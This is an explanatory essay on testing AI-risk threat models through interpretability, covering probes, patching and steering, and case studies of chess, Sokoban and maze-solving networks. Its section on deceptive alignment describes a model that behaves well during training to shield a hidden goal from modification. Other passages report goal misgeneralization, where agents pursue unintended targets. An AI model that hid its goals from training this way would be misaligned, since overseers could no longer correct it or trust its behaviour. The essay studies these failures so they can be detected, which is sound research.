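# Testing AI Risk Threat Models by Looking Inside Neural Networks

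## What the threat models predict inside a network

The designers of a neural network choose its structure and a way of scoring its outputs, and a training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the scores are good. Nobody chooses the method by which the finished network produces its outputs, and usually nobody knows it in any detail. Several arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rest partly on claims about that method. They claim that training may produce networks that search for good actions, pursue goals other than the intended ones, or hide such goals. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could come to cause serious harm. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes, done by examining and altering its internal workings. It offers a way to check the steps of a threat model that happen inside the network.

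In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, listed 19 arguments he had heard for why such research would reduce existential risk. Item 6 is to look for empirical examples of theorised future threats, such as inner misalignment, in which a network ends up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Nanda wrote that real examples would make it easier to convince sceptics that the problem exists, and might bring more people to work on it. He added that if the problem proves very hard, examples of "models that seem aligned but are actually deceptive" would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. A small discussion group rated all 19 items and put this one fourth, behind speeding up alignment research and two kinds of auditing, though Nanda warned readers not to take the off-the-cuff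 ratings seriously.

The item is only a few lines long, in a post that Nanda wrote in one to three hours, and he did not specify what to look for. A 2023 follow-up, *Impact stories for model internals*, is a little more concrete, suggesting finding out whether a model's computation involves planning or is closer to "a pile of heuristics", on the grounds that inputs and outputs alone may not provide comparable evidence. Claims precise enough to test come from the wider literature on threat models.

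### From search to deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Good results alone therefore don't show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a design that works was done by the person who designed it. Similarly, a network may play a game well because training has given it good rules of thumb (heuristics), or because it runs its own search at every move. A network that runs its own search is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses is its mesa-objective, which training produces without any programmer writing it down.

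Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to learn search when situations vary too much for stored answers to work. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, but a network that played chess well might have to learn something like a tree search, trying out moves and replies, because one general procedure takes far less space to store than a good answer for every position. Planning is the kind of search that matters most for AI risk. A network plans when it forms candidate sequences of actions, evaluates their predicted consequences and acts on the result. Researchers disagree about how much of this a network must do to count as searching.

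A network that plans may still pursue the right goal. The problem arises when a different goal would lead to the same results throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but it would earn the same score if its goal were to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might head for either.

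*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows this failure in real systems, where a model stays competent in a new situation but behaves as though it had a goal other than the intended one. One agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had an expert bot to copy. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway. It still steered round obstacles skilfully while its reward fell, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When they flipped its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of competence and not evidence about its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simpler case in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learns to go to the end of the level, because the two went together in training.

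Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring search or an internal representation of a goal, so behaviour alone can establish it. Interpretability is needed for the stronger claim that the network contains something that works as a goal. That claim bears on how the network will act in untested situations.

Under deceptive alignment, a model whose goal differs from the training goal also has a reason to conceal it, because behaving well in training lets the model keep its goal and act on it later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, while the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many of five runs as possible. Training can alter the robot after each of the first two runs, but not after that. If the robot heads for B straight away, it gets there only once, because training then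 rewrites its objective. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the other three. This incentive exists only if the network's objective extends across training updates, the network has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end.

These claims build on one another, but evidence for one does not establish the next. A network can plan without having a wrong goal. It can have a wrong goal without deceiving anybody, as the sphere-visiting agent did in plain view. Deceptive alignment in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues needs an internal search, a wrong objective and all three of the conditions above, so it is much the most demanding claim. It is also the one on which training behaviour throws least light, since, as Shah and colleagues point out, a deceptive model and one that does the task as intended would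 act identically in training. (Some researchers still hold that well-designed behavioural tests are enough.)

Each claim has a duller rival that would produce the same behaviour:

| Claim | What should be inside the network if it is true | Duller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The network plans | Internal states that stand for possible future actions and their predicted results, and a choice of action that shifts when a researcher alters them | Learned heuristics: the situation triggers a stored response that happens to be good |
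| It pursues an unintended goal | Something that tracks the unintended target, such as red objects, and controls action across many different situations | A correlated cue: a habit tied to some feature that accompanied reward in training, with no target behind it |
| It hides that goal | A representation of what training rewards, separate from the network's own objective, and behaviour that depends on both and on whether training or oversight is still going on | Confusion about instructions: the model misread the request, or faced conflicting ones, and its misleading output serves no aim |

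### Present or used

One run of a network from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Researchers have four basic tools for working on them:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the activations, for instance whether a maze's exit lies to the left. It is often linear, meaning that it only takes a weighted sum of the activations.
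- Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input, to see whether the output depends on them.
- Ablation removes or zeroes part of the network to see what stops working.
- Steering changes activations in a chosen direction during a run, typically by adding a multiple of some vector, in order to change behaviour.

Unlike probes, which only read a network's internal values, the other tools interfere with its computation, and the strength of an interpretability result depends mostly on that difference. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values, i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output copies the second value and ignores the other two. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value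 will recover i + j perfectly, but replacing that 5 with any other number leaves the output at 9, because the network doesn't use the first value to produce its output.

Large networks offer many more chances to mistake what a probe can find for what the model uses. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed the two were the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list several ways this assumption can fail. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may have picked up another feature that tends to occur with the property of interest. Or the probe may be flexible enough to work out the answer itself or fit noise. Training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels is a partial safeguard. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels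 means little. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

Interventions can also mislead. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two known problems with erasing a property from a network's activations. The erasure may leave enough behind for the network to recover the property, or it may damage correlated properties, so that behaviour changes for the wrong reason. Similarly, Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network does not normally use.

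### What a result is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these tools can add. Suppose a researcher starts out 20% confident that some network plans. She trains a probe to read the network's future moves from its current activations, and it works. If the network plans, the probe had a 0.95 chance of working. If the network does not plan, the chance was still 0.6, because the current position goes a long way towards fixing the later moves and a classifier can pick up on that. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should now be

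0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.19 / 0.67,

or about 28%. An accurate probe has hardly moved her, since she would probably have seen the same thing anyway.

Next she patches in activations that represent a different future move, and the network changes its present move to match. Suppose this result had a 0.9 chance if the network plans and a 0.1 chance if it does not, and that the two tests err independently. Her confidence that the network plans rises from 28% to about 78%. Someone who started at 5% would reach only about 43% after the same two results.

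It is generous to assume that the probe and patching results are independent. If she used the probe to decide which activations to patch, whatever made the probe's result misleading may well make the patching result misleading too. An intervention can also look successful because it damaged something else in the network. If the chance of a misleading success is 0.4 rather than 0.1, the final figure drops from 78% to 47%.

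A null result is worth very little until someone has measured how often the method succeeds, for example on a model organism, a model deliberately built to have a known property so that methods can be tested on it. A researcher may be able to check every part of a small network, but in a large model she has to choose a layer, a component and a position in the input, and she can train a probe only for a property that someone has already named and labeled. The computation may also be spread over many parts, or run along several routes at once, so that removing one of them changes nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that her search would detect planning only 30% of the time when it is present and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Finding nothing would then lower her confidence that the model plans from 20% to about 16%. If the search detected real planning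 95% of the time, finding nothing would lower her confidence to about 1%.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a decoder could tell from a language model's activations, in small symbolic worlds, which of two options the model had not chosen would have led onward. The decoder was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the method had passed its positive controls, which check that it can detect what it should. Sion declined to conclude that the model represents no such futures, because a failed detection is evidence only against what that method could have found in the cases it covered. *Impact stories for model internals* similarly argues that finding a dangerous capability is useful even if the method was hacky, but that finding none is reassuring only if the search was extremely thorough.

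### Possible, present or common

A convincing positive result may show that something can occur, that it occurs in a particular model, or that it is common, and each conclusion needs different evidence. One clear case can show that training can produce a wrong goal, even if researchers designed the training to produce it. A claim about a particular model requires interventions on that model because, as Barez and colleagues note, an intervention that works in one model may not work in another. To show that something is common, researchers need a sample of networks that nobody selected for misbehaving.

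That last kind of evidence is the hardest to obtain. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so those examples provide little evidence about how likely it is in practice. They propose varying features at test time that stayed fixed throughout training, and measuring what fraction of them lead the model to pursue the wrong goal.

Nanda's two reasons for wanting examples require different amounts of evidence. A single well-documented case might persuade a sceptic that inner misalignment is real and worth some people's time. Justifying a slowdown would take more, because it would be expensive and those paying for it could fairly ask how often the problem occurs in systems that nobody built to exhibit it.

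## Testing whether a network plans ahead

To test for planning, a researcher has to decide what would count as a plan and then find one among thousands of activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) gives a procedure for testing whether a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts under their influence. The researcher first guesses which concepts a planner would need for the task and trains probes to look for them. She then follows the decoded plans while the network computes, to see whether they take shape and whether the network drops or improves the bad ones. Finally, she alters a plan inside the network and checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

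A network that relies on heuristics might well pass the probing step, but there would be no obvious reason for its decoded plan to improve with extra computing time, or for an edit to that plan to change the network's route many moves later. Games suit this procedure because the rules are known and researchers can say in advance what a good plan looks like.

### Chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. In normal play, the engine combines a network that suggests moves with a tree search that programmers wrote. Jenner and colleagues used only the network, so any look-ahead (using information about possible future moves to choose the present one) had to happen within a single forward pass. Without the search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess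 site Lichess. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

A strong player can handle many positions on general principles, so the researchers looked for ones that seem to demand calculation. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker version could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. If Leela finds the knight sacrifice by looking ahead, it should hold information about h4, and its choice of the sacrifice should depend on that information.

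For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, choosing changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so a fall of 1.88 multiplies the odds by about 0.15 and lowers a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's target also matter, unsurprisingly. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

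Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. A transformer moves information between positions through components called attention heads, and one of these, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries it from the third move's target square to the first move's. Zeroing the single number that controls this transfer lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 such numbers together. Other heads carry information along the paths of legal knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's target square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, as one would expect if Leela uses those heads to work out what the piece could do from there. A probe identified the third move's target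 square 92% of the time, against 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

The interventions make it hard to explain Leela's play in these puzzles by heuristics alone. Keeping only solved puzzles was sensible, because when Leela fails nobody knows which line of play to look for. But the 92% therefore covers only hard positions in which Leela found the best move, and doesn't measure how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% before filtering, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the squares differ. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

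Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied that question using a separate set of 609 puzzles. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made Leela choose the alternative line, which suggests that it had represented both. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but the probe's accuracy there was low, and seven moves seems close to the limit. Which parts of the network were involved depended on the position. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head had much effect.

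### A solution the network does not play

Leela sometimes works out the winning move and then plays something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have played at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

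Leela still looked ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the chess experiments above, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The late layers had overridden the answer, usually replacing a check or a capture with a quiet move. The researchers suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. When they steered layer 13 to put less weight on guarding against the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

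That figure probably overstates how much of the problem is a simple override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also led Leela to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had previously solved. It added 519 new solutions overall, but made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Puzzles reward aggression, so a more aggressive player will do better on them for several reasons. The training objective did not cause the problem. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the 8,648 puzzles, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela had apparently carried over a habit that works in ordinary games to positions where the habit fails.

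Finding an algorithm in a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do, because other computations also affect the output and may outweigh the algorithm. A researcher could find a planner in an AI system, read its plan correctly, and still predict the wrong action. Harmless behaviour in tests also wouldn't show that the system had not worked out a harmful plan, because other computations might have overridden the plan and might stop doing so if circumstances changed. To predict behaviour, the researcher would need to know which other computations affect the output and whether they outweigh the planner in the situations she cares about.

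### Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets inside a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. The network most researchers have studied is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned from reward alone, without an explicit model of the game's rules. It has three layers, each with a memory arranged as a grid matching the board, and it updates them three times before every action. Because the memory carries over from one action to the next, a researcher can give the network extra computation steps by making the player stand still.

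*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studies this network because understanding how networks plan and represent objectives might help to detect or correct goal misgeneralization. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about the same work from the research group FAR AI, reports that the network often walks in circles before tackling a level. When it is given time to think at the start, 75% of the circles in the first five steps disappear, and it sometimes solves levels on which it would otherwise have rushed into a dead end. One commenter asked how anybody knew that the network used the extra time to search, rather than to extract more complicated features from the current board, as a deeper network would.

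Bush and colleagues could address that question because they looked inside the network. They guessed that a planner would track, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box to leave it will go. (Either can be "never".) Linear probes that read only the 32 activations at a square recovered both far better than probes that read the raw board. When drawn as arrows, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

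The researchers then made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates, and the decoded plans became better predictions of what it eventually did. In some levels, the arrows first followed a blocked route and then switched to a longer one. In others, the network reassigned a box to a different target. These examples are the evidence for evaluation, which is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative.

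For the last step, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In layer 3, this made the player take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6%. Vectors of similar size from random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The random-probe results for walking varied enormously from probe to probe, so the comparison for boxes is more convincing. An attempt counted only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route, so the edits probably did not work by damaging the network.

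### How the Sokoban network searches

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the algorithm used by another network of the same design from its weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, which store the network's planned routes. For example, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square.

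Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network first marks short pieces of route at the box and at the target. Each update extends them by a few squares, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, straight on or round a corner, until they meet the target or an obstacle. If a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When two routes survive, the "down" and "right" channels are both active on the box's square, and each suppresses the other. If one is slightly stronger, its lead soon grows until only that channel is active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

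They also erased the information that groups of channels had stored from earlier steps, while leaving the channels able to process recent input. Erasing it from the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased it from the other 37 channels. Part of that gap could be due to the path group being larger, so they repeated the test on 37 path channels picked at random. The solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

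Editing the path channels directly also controlled the network's moves better than editing along the directions that earlier probes had found. The success rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for box moves and from 20.7% to 53.2% for player moves. The probes had given some weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that their network is an example. They point to its planning process, and to path-channel values that work somewhat like estimates of how good each move is. These learned values differ from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not track a plan's length. The network still tends to take shorter routes, because it extends every route at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first. The researchers exploited this to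 make it take the longer of two routes.

Von Oswald and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that transformers can optimize an objective while they run, by fitting a linear regression to examples in their input. Taufeeque and colleagues object that this isn't agentic behaviour. A regression produces a prediction, whereas the Sokoban network chooses a series of actions that change its surroundings.

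Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible plans and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network seems to search, since it builds alternative routes, discards some and chooses among the rest. Its objective is harder to locate. A textbook search program keeps a single description of the whole board and gives each candidate plan a score. This network handles each box separately, each layer has its own plan and values, and a route's value emerges as activations spread along the route and settle. Counting this as an explicit objective requires a loose reading of the definition, though perhaps still a reasonable one.

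The missing step penalty is weak evidence that the network has a wrong goal. The way the network builds routes already favors short ones, roughly as the penalty was meant to teach it to, and Taufeeque and colleagues themselves call the difference benign. They have a good case that training can produce a planner, but they have not found one that competently pursues a goal its designers did not want.

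The design also makes planning unusually easy to learn and to see, because the network's memory is shaped like the board and it repeats the same computation at every update. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network of a different type and in a network that plays a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

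*Searching for Search*, a forum post by NicholasKees and janus (2022), argues that the most worrying kind of search is general-purpose search, which can accept a new target and break an unfamiliar problem into smaller ones. The Sokoban network can handle new layouts and even extra boxes, but its goal is fixed in its weights. Another post, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, draws the same distinction. It calls a maze-solving network "technically a learned optimizer" but says its range of goals is too narrow to teach us much about more capable optimizers.

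NicholasKees and janus also expect advanced search to look different from a list of candidate plans. A chess player may search for threats that any good plan must deal with, and a probe for candidate moves would miss this. If they are right, the success of these methods in Sokoban, where the plan can be drawn as a set of arrows on the board, is weak evidence that they would find search in a language model.

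They also doubt that transformers can run many familiar search algorithms in one pass. A layer can't pass information back to itself, so the network has to learn a routine again in each layer that uses it, and the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Depth may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with k layers (k ≥ 3) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while searching a graph (a set of linked points), because each further layer can double the distance covered. With ten layers, that is 129 steps. However, this proof shows only that suitable weights exist. Their proof that training finds such weights covers only two-layer transformers, which learn from curated examples and write out the search one step at a time.

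### Planning inside language models

The evidence that language models plan within a forward pass is more limited. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next, such as a change in a relationship. The probes beat base rates for at least four events ahead, but their advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was clear only for the next event. Steering along a probe's direction changed the share of social events in stories by the model OLMo. Steering gave no comparable control over Gemma, although the probe worked about as well there. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test, in which a representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. When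 the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", internal features for "accountant" help it choose "an" over "a", and removing such features makes it worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but did not shape the line to lead up to it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that only one of the models it tested, Gemma-3-27B, stored a rhyme at the line break in a form that affected what the model wrote. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so weak results in models this small are a poor guide to much larger ones.

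## Finding out which goal a network pursues

Evidence that a network plans does not show which goal it is pursuing, and its behavior during training may not show this either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner led to the same moves. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

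Langosco and colleagues treat working out an agent's goal as a problem of Bayesian inference. If τ is the path that an observer has seen the agent take, her relative confidence in two candidate goals, R and R′, is

P(R | τ) / P(R′ | τ) = [P(τ | R) / P(τ | R′)] × [P(R) / P(R′)].

When both goals lead to the same path, the first ratio on the right is 1, so watching more training mazes does not change how much she favours R over R′. Moving the cheese helps her distinguish between two goals only if they now lead to different paths. An agent that still runs to the end of the level after the coin is moved could be heading right, or heading for the tall wall that the coin used to be beside. Langosco and colleagues trained such an agent and needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

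Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze networks, varying the area that could contain the cheese. For the network that others have studied most, that area was the top-right 5×5 squares. The two goals no longer coincide exactly, since a mouse that only went to the corner would often miss the cheese. But "find the cheese wherever it is" and "go to the top right, then look for the cheese" would still lead to similar behavior in training. When the cheese is outside that area, this mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

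### Opening up the mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tried to predict from the maze alone whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, and left out mazes with the cheese in the area where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the top-right corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line.

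The effect of straight-line distance is odd because the walls determine how far the mouse has to walk. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that cheese that looks close triggers cheese-seeking. But the effect is modest. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%, compared with 75.9% when the cheese's distance from the corner was left out. In three of 13 networks from the series, the straight-line distance had no weight in the regression.

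Next, the researchers looked inside the network. Halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose high values tracked the cheese's position, then replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was elsewhere in the second maze, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The second figure should have been close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they probably carry other information too.

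The researchers could also set a target by hand. When they removed the cheese and set a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to the target. Averaged over all squares in 13×13 mazes, the result was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are per-step averages, so if every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

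The last intervention used steering. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner, and adding it drew the mouse to the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

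### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, which different situations activate. The rival view is that it has a single mesa-objective that training got wrong. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier forum post on the same work, connects the several-goals view with shard theory, which holds that trained agents are collections of such situation-dependent influences. In the comments, Turner points out that going to the corner would not have maximised reward in training, so the network can't have swapped one reward-maximising goal for another.

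The results are evidence against the idea that the mouse pursues only the cheese or only the corner. They are weaker evidence against a single objective that assigns value to both and discounts each by its distance, because such an objective would also make the choice depend on the maze. The best evidence against that objective is the straight-line effect, which is small. Nobody has shown that this network plans, as the Sokoban network does when it compares routes by their learned values. One reader thought the mouse was too weak to tell us much about smarter agents, and predicted that a single goal would describe networks better as their performance improved.

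In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers to guess his team's results before any were published. Their probabilities for a single mesa-objective ranged from 0.5% to 80%. Turner said the team would post its own answers later. The published results allow only a rough check of the readers' guesses. One reader was 75% confident that editing under 10% of the activations would not get the mouse to either the top left or the bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. Turner later estimated, without calculating the rates, that editing about 11 of the 32,768 activations worked half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. The reader's guess was apparently correct for the bottom right but wrong for the top left.

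### Where the mouse goes wrong

A follow-up study of the same network looked at its last convolutional layer, just before the stage that picks a move, and found channels that work like direction signals. High values in channel 121 mean "go up", and high values in channel 73 mean "go right". In training mazes, when the mouse stood at a decision square and channel 73 was high, the cheese lay to the right 98% of the time, and the mouse went right. With the cheese outside its training area, the mouse still went right 98% of the time, but in about two-thirds of those cases the corner lay to the right and the cheese did not.

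The later layers therefore seem to work as before, but the signal they receive now often points to the corner. To test this, the researcher put the cheese at the bottom right of 1,000 mazes and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel affects the route, but the test was favourable because a mouse that starts at the bottom left seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom right. The test also doesn't explain why the signal points to the corner.

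Another researcher trained a smaller network on Heist, a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before it can reach a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, the agent could have gone straight for the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. This network uses the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activation, and strongly negative values mark the parts of the maze the agent has not yet visited. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. When the researcher set the activations for three of the four arms to zero, the agent always took the remaining arm.

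In the first of those results, the agent may have behaved as if it already had the blue key, without any change in its goal. Activations rise during a game as the agent collects keys, so adding a constant makes the network's state resemble a later stage, when the green key is the next target.

### Belief or desire

A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post raised the same doubt about the mouse, asking why they called channel 55 part of its motivation to seek cheese when the channel might only encode where the mouse believes the cheese is. If somebody changes a restaurant's address in your phone, you will drive to the wrong place, but you will be no less hungry. The same question applies to the cheese vector. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, but that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was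 within about two squares of its position in the first. If subtracting the vector removed the mouse's interest in cheese, the cheese's position should not matter.

Turner replied that changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is does change its motivation, because motivation has to be made of simpler operations that don't individually look like motives. Grietzer added that different cheese channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would not happen if they only recorded the cheese's position. The commenter accepted that motives reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent, because its complicated plans would make its response to a given false belief hard to predict. Turner agreed and said that such control was not his main interest.

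To separate the two readings, researchers could train a mouse in mazes where the cheese is sometimes poisonous and the colour of the walls shows which kind it is, then write a false cheese position into the equivalent of channel 55. If the channel encodes a belief, the mouse should approach that position when the wall colour indicates good cheese and avoid it when the colour indicates poison. If it encodes a target, the mouse should approach in both cases. Another commenter proposed a simpler experiment, subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. At the input, this deletes the cheese from the picture, so the layer at which the subtraction stops working may be where the network has begun to choose its moves.

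*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* looks for something closer to desire in an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a survival game resembling Minecraft. Probes could identify the agent's likely current goal from its activations, but probes on the raw game state did just as well, and steering along the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued. Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on other rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the altered weights into the original, which then did as well at the new task as the copy. A false belief is a less natural explanation for this change, because the altered agent responds differently to the same observations. Still, the researcher suspected that the transplant only strengthened reflexes the agent already had. The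 method also installs a goal, which is easier than finding out which goal a network already has.

### Goals in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in text-based grids of up to 15×15 cells. They used a probe on the model's activations to classify each cell as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, with about 70% accuracy. The probe found 83–99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal, so the map it recovered was blurred.

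The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on that map. On average, 82.5% were, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that many of the model's errors come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, slightly more of the moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. The researchers also used a second probe to try to read the model's next ten moves. Just after the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but it rarely got more than a few moves in a row right.

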